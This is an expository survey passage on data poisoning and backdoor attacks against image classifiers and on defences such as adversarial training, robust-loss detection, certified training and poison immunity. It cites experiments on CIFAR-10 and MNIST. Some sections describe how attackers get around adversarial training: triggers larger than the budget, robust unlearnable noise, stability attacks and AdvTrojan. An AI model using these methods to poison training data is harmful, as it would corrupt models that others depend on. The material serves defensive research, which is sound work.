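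The theorem does not depend on how the attacker chose the changes. But it helps only if the adversarial risk is low, and it does not guarantee that training will make the risk low. If we count errors instead of measuring loss, accuracy on the originals must be at least as high as robust accuracy on the poisoned images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 45.8% on test images. If a network had the same robust accuracy on its poisoned training set, the theorem would guarantee only 45.8% accuracy on the originals.

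Two practical problems weaken the guarantee further. PGD can miss the worst change, and the true adversarial risk is then higher than the measured risk. Good performance on the training images must also carry over to new images, which the theorem does not cover. Tao and colleagues list generalisation as a limitation and suggest that certified training could replace PGD.

### How well it works in practice

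Tao and colleagues tested six delusive attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The attacker and the defender both had an $L_\infty$ budget of about 8/255. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

| Change to the training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| Noise from a trained generator | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% |
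| Adversarial change to each image | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Change that makes each image easier to classify | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| One adversarial pattern per class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
| One helpful pattern per class | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |

Adversarial training kept accuracy above 82% in every case, while the worst attacks reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks to chance. In the last row, which is the most surprising, the attacker added the same faint random pattern to every image of a class, and the ordinary network apparently learned the patterns instead of the animals and vehicles.

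A small model in the same paper shows how this protection works. Each example has one strong feature with an average size of 1 and many faint features with an average size of 0.01, all with random noise of standard deviation 1. With 10,000 faint features, the best possible classifier has a theoretical accuracy of 92.1%. An attacker who shifts every faint feature by 0.02 reverses the sign of its average, and a classifier fitted to the poisoned data is then only 50% accurate on clean data. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.02 gives the faint features no weight, so the classifier uses only the strong feature and is 84.1% accurate.

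The theorem requires the defender's budget to be at least as large as the attacker's. With a smaller budget, the original image may lie outside the region the search covers, and the inequality can fail. A larger budget keeps the inequality true but raises the adversarial risk, which weakens the guarantee.

In practice, smaller budgets often worked. Tao and colleagues ran $L_2$ versions of five of the attacks with a size of 0.5, and the best training budgets were between about 0.1 and 0.4. But those attackers had not planned for adversarial training, and others design attacks to exploit a training budget that is too small.

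### What if the test image carries a trigger?

A backdoor attacker changes the test image as well as the training data. Tao and colleagues do not cover this case, but their argument extends to it directly. Suppose the poisoning moves each training image by at most $\epsilon_p$, and the attacker later adds a trigger $t$ of size at most $\epsilon_t$. The distance between the triggered original and the poisoned training image is then

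$$\|(x_i+t)-\hat{x}_i\| \;\le\; \|x_i-\hat{x}_i\| + \|t\| \;\le\; \epsilon_p+\epsilon_t$$

If the training budget is at least $\epsilon_p+\epsilon_t$, the search around $\hat{x}_i$ covers the triggered original, and the rest of the proof still holds. The adversarial risk on the poisoned data is then an upper bound on the ordinary risk on triggered images. For example, a budget of 8/255 would cover training changes and a test-time trigger of up to 4/255 each.

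The defender needs a smaller budget if the attacker adds one fixed pattern to some training images, uses the same pattern at test time, and changes nothing else. Adding the trigger to the original version of a poisoned image gives exactly the image in the training set, and adding it to any other training image moves that image by $\epsilon_t$, so a budget of $\epsilon_t$ is enough.

Even a trigger within the perturbation budget can succeed on as many images as an adversarial attack can make the network misclassify. On CIFAR-10 that can be about half the images, so this limit does not rule out attacks such as Grond, whose faint trigger survived adversarial training.

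Patches are a much bigger problem for the theorem. Turning a black pixel white changes its value by 255 out of 255, and no useful network can be robust to an $L_\infty$ budget of that size. At about half that budget, 128/255, the search can already turn every image into the same uniform grey, which the network has to give a single label. With ten equally common classes, its robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 10%, so the theorem guarantees nothing better than guessing. This is consistent with the experiments in which patches survived adversarial training at ordinary budgets.

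A different perturbation set could help, because the theorem works with any measure of distance. A defender who knew that the patch always covered the bottom-right corner could allow any change there and none elsewhere. The animal would stay visible, so the network could still achieve low adversarial risk.

Tao and colleagues tried something similar on images that had a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. Both parts indicated which of two classes the image belonged to, and ordinary networks relied only on the digit. When they randomised the digits at test time, accuracy fell to about 49%. Standard adversarial training with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 did little better. When they instead trained with perturbations that could change the digit in any way but not the photograph, accuracy with random digits was between 88.6% and 91.2%. This is hard to use against backdoors, though,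 because a defender rarely knows where a trigger will be.

The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Adversarial training also suppressed the Blended attack, which the theorem does not cover because the attack's trigger exceeded the perturbation budget and its poisoned images had false labels.

### Why false labels break the proof

If an attacker adds a faint trigger to an image of a truck and labels it "bird", the clean truck still lies within $\epsilon$ of the poisoned image, but the third step of the proof now concerns the wrong label. The adversarial risk is an upper bound on the loss for the clean truck with the label "bird", so reducing it pushes the network towards classifying the clean truck as a bird.

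Some protection remains if most of the labels are correct. Suppose an attacker relabels a share $\alpha$ of the training set and leaves the rest alone, and the trigger lies inside the perturbation set. Let $R$ be the network's adversarial error rate on the whole set. Even if all of those errors fall on the correctly labelled images, the trigger can fool the network on at most a share

$$\frac{R}{1-\alpha}$$

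of them. With 5% of the images relabelled and an adversarial error rate of 10%, that is about 10.5%. A network with a low adversarial error rate therefore resists the trigger on most of these images despite the false labels. But the false labels also make a low error rate harder to reach, and a defender can use this as a warning sign.

### Room for a backdoor

Naren Manoj and Avrim Blum developed this idea in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. Their model has two classes and a learner that tries to minimize training errors. The attacker takes images from outside the target class, puts a trigger on them, labels them as the target class and adds them to the training set. The backdoor has to work on nearly all triggered inputs without affecting accuracy on natural ones.

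Whether this is possible depends on what they call memorization capacity. It measures how much a family of classifiers can learn about unusual inputs without changing what it does on natural ones. Formally, it is the largest number $k$ of separate sets of inputs $X_1,\dots,X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$, the family contains a classifier $\hat{h}$ with

$$\hat{h}(x)=b_i \text{ for all } x\in X_i \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\hat{h}(x)=h^*(x)\right]=1$$

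Here $h^*$ is the true classifier and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of natural inputs. For backdoors, the relevant sets consist of non-target images with a possible trigger added.

If the top-left pixel is black in every natural image of a handwritten digit, and black has the value zero, a linear classifier's weight on that pixel can take any value without affecting its predictions on natural images. An attacker who whitens the pixel in some mislabelled training images can make the classifier learn a large weight, which turns the pixel into a trigger. More generally, if images have $d$ pixel values but natural images vary in only $s$ independent directions, the memorization capacity is at least $d-s$.

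Manoj and Blum proved that a capacity of at least one is sufficient for a backdoor. Some classifier in the family then fits both the clean and the poisoned examples perfectly, so a learner that minimises training errors will find such a classifier. With enough poisoned examples, the classifier's behaviour on them generalises to new triggered images. The number needed depends on the complexity of the family and the success rate the attacker wants, but not on the number of clean examples. The poison rate can therefore be arbitrarily small if the dataset is large enough.

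They also proved that a backdoor attack needs non-zero capacity to succeed. If the capacity is zero for the available triggers, any classifier that gives all triggered images the target label also misclassifies some natural images. For example, the capacity is zero for linear classifiers through the origin when natural data can appear anywhere in a convex region, because any change to the dividing line changes some natural predictions.

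The necessity result depends on a strict definition of success. An attacker who accepts fooling the network only half the time, or slightly reducing its clean accuracy, may still succeed at zero capacity. The sufficiency result is probably more relevant to deep networks, because they usually have far more flexibility than the task requires and few natural photographs contain a trigger such as a small checkerboard in one corner.

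### Robust loss as a warning

Ordinary training can use this spare capacity to fit both the clean and the poisoned examples with one classifier, so it shows no sign of a problem. Robust training creates a conflict if the trigger belongs to the perturbation set. The classifier must still label a clean truck image "truck" after the trigger is added, but the poisoned examples require it to label a truck image with the trigger "bird".

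Manoj and Blum based a procedure on this conflict. The learner finds the classifier with the lowest robust loss on the training set, where robust loss is the share of examples for which some allowed change leads to a wrong answer. If that loss is below a threshold, the learner keeps the classifier. Otherwise, it rejects the dataset as corrupted.

They proved that, with enough data, one of two things will happen with high probability:

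- The robust loss is low. It is then also low on new natural images, so triggers from the known family rarely work.
- The dataset contains many poisoned examples. A classifier that fitted all the data robustly would have to give triggered trucks both labels, which is impossible, so the robust loss is high.

A small number of poisoned examples may not raise the loss above the threshold. The learner then accepts the dataset, but the resulting classifier still resists the trigger. A high loss does not identify the poisoned examples, and a defender who rejects the dataset still has no model.

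The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The learner knows the family of possible triggers and trains against all of them.
- Adding a trigger does not change an image's true label.
- The learner can find the classifier with the lowest robust loss exactly. Manoj and Blum note that this may be computationally intractable.
- The family of classifiers contains the true one, so a perfect fit to clean data is possible.
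- The robust loss on a large enough sample is close to the robust loss on the whole distribution.

The fourth assumption is doubtful in practice on CIFAR-10, because networks have a high adversarial error rate even without poison. This baseline is too high for a rise to stand out. When the trigger lies outside the perturbation set, the error rate may not rise at all. Zhao and Wressnegger's networks had about the same robust accuracy with and without BadNets patches in the training data.

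### The trigger in the MNIST trial

Manoj and Blum tested this procedure on MNIST because researchers can train fairly robust networks on it. The X-shaped trigger was in the top-left corner and changed each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The PGD training budget was also 0.3, so the trigger was inside the perturbation set. They trained a small convolutional network for two epochs at each poison rate. The table gives the results for target digit 0.

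| Poison rate | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Robust loss on training data, adversarial training | Clean test error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 24% | 3% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 41% | 6% |

Across all ten target digits, the backdoor's highest success rate after adversarial training was 6%, for digit 9 at a poison rate of 30%. With ordinary training, the network misclassified only about 1% of its training images at every poison rate, so the training error did not reveal the poisoning.

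The robust loss rose by roughly the poison rate, as the theory predicts for a network that classifies nearly every poisoned example differently from the attacker's label. At a poison rate of 5%, the rise was only four percentage points. Manoj and Blum estimated the loss from 5,000 images, with a sampling error of up to about two points. A defender who had never trained on a clean version of the data would have little reason to find a loss of 13% suspicious. This matters less because the backdoor had failed anyway.

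On the same dataset and with the same budget, Weng and colleagues' sticker worked on 67.2% of images after adversarial training. The two results are compatible because the sticker overwrites pixels and can change them by as much as 1.0, more than three times the budget of 0.3. A network can therefore keep its predictions stable under changes within the budget and still respond to the sticker. It cannot do this with the faint "X", whose changes are within the budget.

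This comparison does not isolate the effect of trigger size, because the labels also differed. Weng and colleagues left them correct. The theory suggests that size matters whether the labels are correct or false. If a trigger fits inside the budget and the network reaches a low adversarial error rate, the trigger will rarely work. Neither theorem applies to a trigger that exceeds the budget. A direct test would use the same "X" at strengths from 0.1 to 1.0, with correct labels in one set of runs and false labels in another.

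### Is it easier to remove the poisoned examples?

Many defences try to find and delete poisoned examples before training the final model. Manoj and Blum asked whether a robust learner could skip this step. They compared two problems. In backdoor filtering, the defender must delete enough poisoned examples for robust training on the rest to work. In robust generalisation, the defender must produce a classifier that resists every trigger in the family on new data.

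A defender who can solve the filtering problem can get a robust classifier almost directly, by filtering the dataset and then running robust training. The proof covers poison rates up to one third.

The reverse takes more work. Suppose a defender has a learning method that produces robust classifiers despite the poison. He can use it as a filter:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves.
2. Train a robust classifier on each half.
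3. Use each classifier to label the half it has not seen.
4. Delete every example whose label in the dataset disagrees with the classifier's prediction.

A robust classifier recognises a triggered truck as a truck, so the procedure deletes the copy labelled "bird". It also deletes some clean images that the classifier gets wrong, but few if the classifier is accurate. The proof covers poison rates up to one sixth and requires a learning method that tolerates twice the actual rate.

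Filtering and robust learning therefore need about the same amount of data. They are also equally hard computationally if the learner can minimise the robust loss efficiently. A robust learning method that made filtering unnecessary could itself be used to filter the data.

This argument relies on the poisoned images having false labels. In a clean-label attack, the patched bird is labeled as a bird and a robust classifier also classifies it as one, so step 4 would not delete it.

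### Certificates that cover the training process

PGD only estimates the worst-case loss, and adversarial training does not calculate what would have happened with different training data. Some researchers have built certificates that cover both training and prediction. For a given test image, these certificates prove that no poisoning within certain limits could have changed the prediction.

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses randomised smoothing, which takes a vote among predictions made after adding random noise. The method makes many copies of the training set, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, trains a network on each copy and takes a vote among the networks' predictions. If the trigger is small compared with the noise, the noisy datasets look much the same with or without it, so the vote can shift only a little.

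Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ a lower limit on the winning label's share of the vote, and $p_B$ an upper limit on the runner-up's share. If the attacker adds a pattern $\delta$ to $r$ training images, the prediction cannot change as long as

$$\frac{2\sqrt{r}\,\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma} < z(p_A)-z(p_B)$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The permitted trigger shrinks as the number of poisoned images grows. The certificate compares networks trained with and without the pattern, but it does not undo false labels. Weber and colleagues say that the system can still be vulnerable to an attacker who only flips labels.

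They tested triggers with an $L_2$ size of 0.1, using 1,000 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. To keep the computation manageable, they fine-tuned pretrained networks on small samples, such as 0.1% of CIFAR-10. They could certify correct predictions for 23% to 25% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images that had fooled an ordinary network, and for 9% to 16% of such images in ImageNette.

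These triggers are tiny. On CIFAR-10, Weber and colleagues used $\sigma=0.2$. Even if all 1,000 networks agreed, their formula would allow a trigger with an $L_2$ size of only about 0.49 in a single poisoned image, or 0.1 in each of 24 images. A black-and-white 3 × 3 patch on a mid-grey image has a size of about 2.6 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the formula could not certify anything against it.

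Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, avoid the large ensemble by following a single training run. They keep a lower and an upper limit on every weight, wide enough to contain the result of any allowed poisoning. At each step, they calculate how far the attacker could have pushed the gradient and widen the limits accordingly. After training, they check whether every network within the limits gives the same label. For a backdoor, the check must also cover every trigger the attacker could add to the test image.

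The method can cover attackers who are limited in how many examples they change, how far they move each image and whether they change its label, as well as attackers who can replace examples completely. The certificates hold only for a fixed starting point, fixed training settings and a fixed data order. With the simplest kind of bounds, the calculation usually less than doubles the training time, but the bounds can become so wide that the certificate is useless.

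Sosnin and colleagues tested a guarantee against poisoning on retinal scans by fine-tuning the last layer of a network they had already trained to be robust. When an attacker could change about 500 images in each batch of 6,000 by more than 0.02 per pixel value, the certified accuracy fell below the network's accuracy before fine-tuning. For backdoors, a test-time change of 0.009 reduced certified accuracy below 50%, even without poisoning. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that change is a little over 2/255, compared with the 8/255 commonly used in adversarial training.

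A low certified accuracy does not prove that an attack exists, because the limits may include weights that no poisoned dataset could produce. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes this uncertainty by writing the poisoning, training and test as one optimisation problem. Solving it gives the exact worst-case attack. So far, the method has worked only on small, linear models.

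Limiting the number of poisoned examples, rather than the size of the changes, avoids the difficulty with patches. One approach divides the training set into separate parts, trains a network on each and takes a vote. A poisoned example can then corrupt only one vote, however large its patch. Sosnin and colleagues compared this approach with their own method, Abstract Gradient Training, on MNIST with flipped labels. An ensemble of 3,000 networks gave stronger guarantees in every case, but it took about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds.

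In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) combine the two kinds of limit. Their method trains on random subsets of the data and adds noise to the images and labels. It has separate limits for the number of poisoned examples and for the changes to each training image, each label and the test image. Weber and colleagues' method is the special case with Gaussian noise and no subsampling. A defender can use the framework to calculate, for example, how much larger a trigger the certificate covers if the attacker poisons fewer images.

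## Can an attacker get around adversarial training?

An attacker who can guess the defender's perturbation set can often get around adversarial training by choosing a trigger that the set does not cover. Among existing attacks, a patch usually survives $L_\infty$ training at 8/255, and a blended picture survives spatial training. Researchers have also designed adaptive attacks using knowledge of the defence. One that tried to plant a backdoor failed, but several that aimed to lower a network's accuracy or robustness succeeded.

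### A backdoor built for adversarial training

In their 2022 preprint, Gao and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor without showing the network the trigger during training. The attacker makes small changes to some images of the target class and leaves their labels correct. The trigger, such as a patch, appears only at test time. The attacker looks for changes $\delta$, none larger than a fixed limit, that minimise

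$$\sum_{i} L\left(\theta^{*}(\delta),\, x_i+t,\, y_t\right)$$

where $t$ is the trigger, $y_t$ is the target label, and $\theta^{*}(\delta)$ stands for the weights that adversarial training produces on the altered dataset.

Solving this exactly would take a full training run for every candidate $\delta$. Gao and colleagues approximated the solution with gradient matching, choosing $\delta$ to push the weights in the same direction as training on triggered images with the target label would.

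The attacker altered 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and tailored the changes to each training method. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Largest change to a training image | Ordinary training | $L_\infty$ training at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.66% | 2.79% |
| 8/255 | 25.10% | 2.67% |
| 16/255 | 48.68% | 2.49% |

The attack probably planted no backdoor in the adversarially trained network. Its success rate did not rise when the attacker could make larger changes, and a network with about 85% clean accuracy will assign a few percent of images to any given wrong class even without a backdoor.

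This is weak evidence that adversarial training is safe. The attack worked on fewer than half of the images even against ordinary training, where many simpler attacks succeed almost every time. Gao and colleagues suspect that the optimisation problem was too hard to solve well, so a better search might succeed. Their visible checkerboard, stamped on half as many images, had already produced a working backdoor under $L_\infty$ training. They did not try the adaptive attack against composite training, and their 2023 journal version omits the experiment.

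Grond, the 2025 attack, is stronger evidence that an attacker can get around adversarial training, because its faint trigger survived it. However, its designers mainly wanted to hide the backdoor from defences that inspect a network's weights. Variants of adversarial training aimed directly at poisoning, such as the one in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), need separate tests against attacks designed to get around them.

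### Poison that exceeds the training budget

More of the work on adaptive attacks concerns availability poisoning, where the "attacker" may be someone who wants to stop companies from training on his photographs. Researchers call images altered for this purpose unlearnable examples. One way to make them is to add error-minimising noise, a faint pattern that makes each image very easy to fit. The network then learns the noise and little about the picture.

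Adversarial training largely removes the effect of this noise. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022), noise of up to 8/255 reduced an ordinary network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.66% to 13.20%. Adversarial training raised it to 71.43% with a budget of 2/255 and to 88.62% with a budget of 4/255, which is almost the same as that training achieves without the noise.

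Fu and colleagues therefore designed noise that keeps the loss low even after the defender has searched for the worst perturbation. The table shows accuracy on clean test images when the attacker's noise is at most 8/255, twice the defender's training budget of 4/255.

| Dataset | No noise | Error-minimising noise | Robust error-minimising noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 48.16% |
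| CIFAR-100 | 64.50% | 63.43% | 27.10% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 66.62% | 63.40% | 41.66% |

The attacker needs the larger budget for a simple reason. Let $\rho_u$ be the limit on the noise and $\rho_a$ the training budget. If $\rho_u\le\rho_a$, the defender's search can cancel the noise completely, so

$$\min_{\|\delta^u\|\le\rho_u}\;\max_{\|\delta^a\|\le\rho_a} L(\theta,\,x+\delta^u+\delta^a,\,y)\;\ge\; L(\theta,\,x,\,y)$$

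If the noise stays within the training budget, the adversarial loss on the altered image is at least as high as the ordinary loss on the original, so the noise cannot make the image easier to fit. A later method in *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) also assumes that the noise exceeds this budget. An attacker who expects training at the usual 8/255 would therefore need changes larger than that, which are easier to see.

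The noise also has to cover nearly all the data. When Fu and colleagues altered 80% of the CIFAR-10 images and trained with a budget of 4/255, clean accuracy was 88.09%, only 1.4 percentage points lower than with no noise. Training on the unaltered 20% alone gave 79.41%, so the network learned a good deal from the altered images. But with a budget of 2/255, adding the altered images to the unaltered 20% did not improve accuracy.

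The effect also depended on the network. A ResNet-50 fell to 40.65%, but a DenseNet-121 kept 81.48%, compared with 83.27% on clean data. Noise that wasn't designed to account for the cropping and flipping of training images had no effect on an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

Other training methods may defeat this kind of poison. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) observes that networks learn both the picture and the noise early in training and only later start to depend on the noise. It introduces a staged training method that prevents this dependence and reports that it defeated all the leading poisoning techniques of the time.

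### Making the network accurate but fragile

An attacker with the same budget as the defender can still damage robust accuracy. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) calls this a stability attack. The attacker slightly strengthens the weak natural features that predict the correct label, so that adversarial training no longer discards them.

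In their linear model, suppose a faint feature averages 0.01 in favour of the correct label, and the attacker and defender each have a budget of 0.02.

1. The attacker raises the feature to 0.03 in the training data.
2. During training, the defender's search subtracts 0.02, which leaves 0.01. The feature still helps, so the network keeps it.
3. At test time the attacker's addition is gone, and the feature is back to 0.01. An adversarial perturbation of 0.02 now turns it into −0.01, which favours the wrong label.

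The poison and the defender's search cancel out, so adversarial training produces the same classifier as ordinary training on the original data. That classifier is accurate on clean inputs, but with 30,000 weak features, one strong feature of size 1, and noise of standard deviation 0.3 in each, its accuracy under adversarial perturbations is below 1%. A classifier that used only the strong feature would be right more than 99% of the time.

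If the attacker instead pushes the features towards the wrong label, the defender's search pushes them further in the same direction, and adversarial training in this model still discards the faint features. This explains why some poison that severely harms ordinary networks has little effect on adversarially trained ones.

Tao and colleagues altered every training image by up to 8/255 and used the same budget for adversarial training. They measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack.

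| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no poison → poison | Robust accuracy, no poison → poison |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.17% → 88.07% | 50.63% → 37.61% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.95% → 96.06% | 57.15% → 38.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15% → 62.22% | 28.38% → 21.51% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34% → 55.92% | 22.99% → 15.61% |

Robust accuracy fell on all four datasets while clean accuracy rose, as the linear model predicts. The loss of robustness is much smaller than in the linear model, where robustness disappears. But a developer who looked only at clean accuracy would think the poisoned data were better than the original. Testing robustness on held-out images from the same poisoned source might not reveal the problem either, because in the linear model the attacker's addition protects those images too.

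These results do not contradict the 2021 theorem on delusive attacks, which protects accuracy on the original images but not robustness to further perturbations.

The defence is to train with a larger budget. In the linear model, the defender needs a budget equal to the attacker's plus the size of the faint features, or 0.03 in the example. For any data, Tao and colleagues prove that twice the attacker's budget is enough, because the search then covers both the poisoning and the test-time perturbation. As with the earlier theorem, this helps only if training achieves low adversarial risk at the larger budget.

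In practice, the best budget was smaller than that. Training on the poisoned CIFAR-10 data at 14/255 gave a clean accuracy of 80.00% and a robust accuracy of 52.92%, the latter slightly higher than training on clean data at 8/255. Blurring the training images helped less, with a robust accuracy of 42.80%. Tao and colleagues recommend a training budget about 1.5 to 1.75 times the attacker's, but a defender rarely knows the attacker's budget, and trying several values takes a separate training run for each.

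A modest amount of clean data also protects the network. Robust accuracy was 43.66% when a fifth of the images were clean and 50.56% when four-fifths were, and the latter is almost the same as without poison.

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) reports a much larger drop in robust accuracy, from 51.71% to 0.57% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.88% to 0.46% on SVHN. The attack builds its poison from features that adversarially trained networks use, because poison made from fragile features doesn't affect them. Comparing these results directly with Tao and colleagues' figures would require the same attacker and defender budgets in both experiments.

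### Making the classes harder to tell apart

In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe a poisoning attack that lowered an adversarially trained network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.31 percentage points, about seven times as much as earlier methods. The attacker's budget and the training budget were both 8/255. Most researchers had believed that poison could hardly reduce clean accuracy if the training budget was at least as large as the attacker's.

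Their method makes images from different classes look alike to the network, which they call entangling the features. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions. One pushes each training image away from the centre of its own class in the network's internal representation. If $f_\theta$ gives that representation and $\mu_y$ is the average for class $y$, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\left\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-\mu_y\right\|_2$$

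The other version pulls each image towards the centre of the nearest other class.

This avoids the obstacle that Fu and colleagues identified, which is that an attacker with no more than the defender's budget cannot make an image easier to fit than the original. The attacker can still make it harder to fit. The 2021 theorem still holds but guarantees little here, because entangled classes keep robust accuracy on the poisoned images low.

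Wen and colleagues say the loss is equivalent to discarding 83% of the training data. This is plausible, since Tao and colleagues got a clean accuracy of 70.99% from adversarial training at 8/255 on a random fifth of CIFAR-10, about 11 points lower than with the full dataset. Wen and colleagues also report that the attack works when only part of the data is poisoned, when the defender uses a larger budget, and against networks the attacker has not seen.

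### Do these results apply to backdoors?

Adversarial training does not always stop availability attacks, even when its budget matches the attacker's, but this does not show that an attacker with the same budget can plant a backdoor.

| Attack | Attacker's budget | Training budget | Effect on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 8/255 | 4/255 | Clean accuracy down 41.35 points |
| Tao and colleagues | 8/255 | 8/255 | Robust accuracy down 13.02 points |
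| Wen and colleagues | 8/255 | 8/255 | Clean accuracy down 13.31 points |
| Gao and colleagues (backdoor) | Up to 16/255 | 8/255 | Trigger works on less than 3% of images |

The headline figures for availability poisoning come from attackers who can alter the whole training set. That is realistic for an organisation that releases its own data, but someone who slips a few images into a dataset collected from the internet has far less influence. In Gao and colleagues' adaptive test, the attacker altered one image in a hundred. At that rate, the attacks of Fu and of Tao would probably have no measurable effect, since one had almost none when a fifth or more of the data was clean, and the other had almost none when four-fifths was clean.

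The goals also differ. A large drop in clean accuracy would expose a backdoor attack. Tao and colleagues' attack avoids such a drop, but the attacker can't control which label the network outputs and still has to compute a perturbation for each test image.

If an attacker can make faint natural features useful to an adversarially trained network again, the same method might make a faint trigger useful too. Researchers could test this by adding a blended trigger to data that already contain Tao and colleagues' poison, then checking whether the backdoor returns under $L_\infty$ training.

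### A trigger that switches off robustness

Some attackers combine a trigger with an adversarial perturbation. Liu, Khalil and colleagues (2021) introduced one such attack, AdvTrojan, in *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples*. Its trigger, a small white square, does not change the network's prediction by itself, but it makes the network vulnerable to small perturbations that the network would otherwise resist.

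The attacker creates this behaviour by using an ordinary, fragile classifier as a teacher. The new network learns to imitate the teacher when the trigger is present and to behave like an adversarially trained network when it is absent. The trigger switches the network's non-robust features back on.

The table gives the infected network's accuracy. The perturbations were at most 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. For the second row, Liu and colleagues put the white square in a random place, so adding a square does not by itself explain the difference between the second and third rows.

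| Test images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.07% | 89.29% |
| Perturbed, square in a random place | 90.79% | 39.82% |
| Perturbed, square in the trigger position | 1.27% | 0.27% |
| Perturbed using a separate ordinary network, square in the trigger position | 10.76% | 1.37% |

The last row means that the attacker can compute an effective perturbation without access to the finished network. He can also aim for a particular label, though less reliably. On CIFAR-10, the network gave the label he wanted for 52% to 87% of images, depending on the class.

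A developer who tested this network for robustness would get roughly the same results as for a genuine adversarially trained one. Testing for an ordinary backdoor would not help much, because the trigger alone leaves the predictions correct. Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for a small pattern that makes a network assign any image to one class, flagged none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

AdvTrojan is most dangerous when someone else trains the model. Liu and colleagues say that an attacker only needs to poison the data, but their training objective searches for adversarial perturbations around the clean images and leaves the triggered ones unchanged. A victim who ran standard adversarial training on the whole dataset would search around the triggered images too, which would teach the network to resist perturbations when the trigger is present, the opposite of what the attacker wants.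 The results are a strong reason to distrust a robust-looking model from an unknown source, but weaker evidence that the attack would work on a victim who trains the model himself.

### Attackers who take part in the training

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server, which combines them. An attacker who joins can choose both his training data and how he trains his copy of the model.

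Liu and colleagues tested AdvTrojan with ten honest participants and one attacker. On CIFAR-10, the shared model's accuracy was about 65% on clean images and on images with only the trigger, and a little over 40% on images with only an adversarial perturbation. It fell to about 12% on images with both. The attack also worked when the server used Krum, a way of combining updates meant to limit the influence of malicious participants.

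*Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) considers an attacker who uses backdoor techniques to weaken the shared model's robustness in general. If the attack succeeds, ordinary adversarial examples work again and the attacker needs no trigger. Even if every honest participant runs adversarial training correctly, a server that receives only updates cannot directly check whether all participants have done so.

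## Can adversarial training be aimed at poisoning itself?

Adversarial training can target poisoning directly if the defender makes poisons during training and teaches the network to classify images correctly in spite of them. This works well against targeted poisoning, where the attacker wants the network to misclassify a particular test image. It works less well against patch triggers, because the defender has trouble finding patches that prepare the network for the ones the attacker uses.

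Jonas Geiping, Liam Fowl and colleagues proposed the method, known as poison immunity, in 2021 in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*.

### How poison immunity works

A targeted attacker picks a test image $x_t$ and a wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$, then looks for small changes $\Delta$ to some training images that minimise

$$L\left(\theta(\Delta),\, x_t,\, y_{\text{adv}}\right)$$

where $\theta(\Delta)$ stands for the weights that result from training on the altered data. Witches' Brew, a 2020 attack also led by Geiping, approximates the solution with gradient matching, as Gao and colleagues did for their adaptive backdoor. The attacker takes one trained network with weights $\theta$ and minimises

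$$1-\cos\left(\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_t, y_{\text{adv}}),\; \sum_i \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i+\Delta_i, y_i)\right)$$

If this number is small, training on the altered images moves the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the target image with the wrong label would. The altered images keep their correct labels, and the target image never appears in the training set.

Ordinary adversarial training changes each image to raise the loss on that same image. In poison immunity, the defender changes some images so that learning from them would cause mistakes on others. For each batch of training images, he does the following:

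1. Split the batch at random into a group to poison and a group of surrogate targets, which stand in for the unknown image the attacker cares about.
2. Give the surrogate targets malicious labels, meaning wrong labels of the kind an attacker would want.
3. Run a poisoning attack on the first group. This produces small changes that would push the network towards the malicious labels.
4. Put the correct labels back on the surrogate targets.
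5. Update the weights using both groups, with the poisoned images and the surrogate targets all correctly labelled.

Suppose a ship is one of the surrogate targets and its malicious label is "frog". The defender alters photographs of frogs so that training on them would make the network more likely to classify the ship as a frog. The defender then trains the network on both the altered frogs and the ship labelled "ship", so it has to learn from the poisoned photographs while still classifying the ship correctly.

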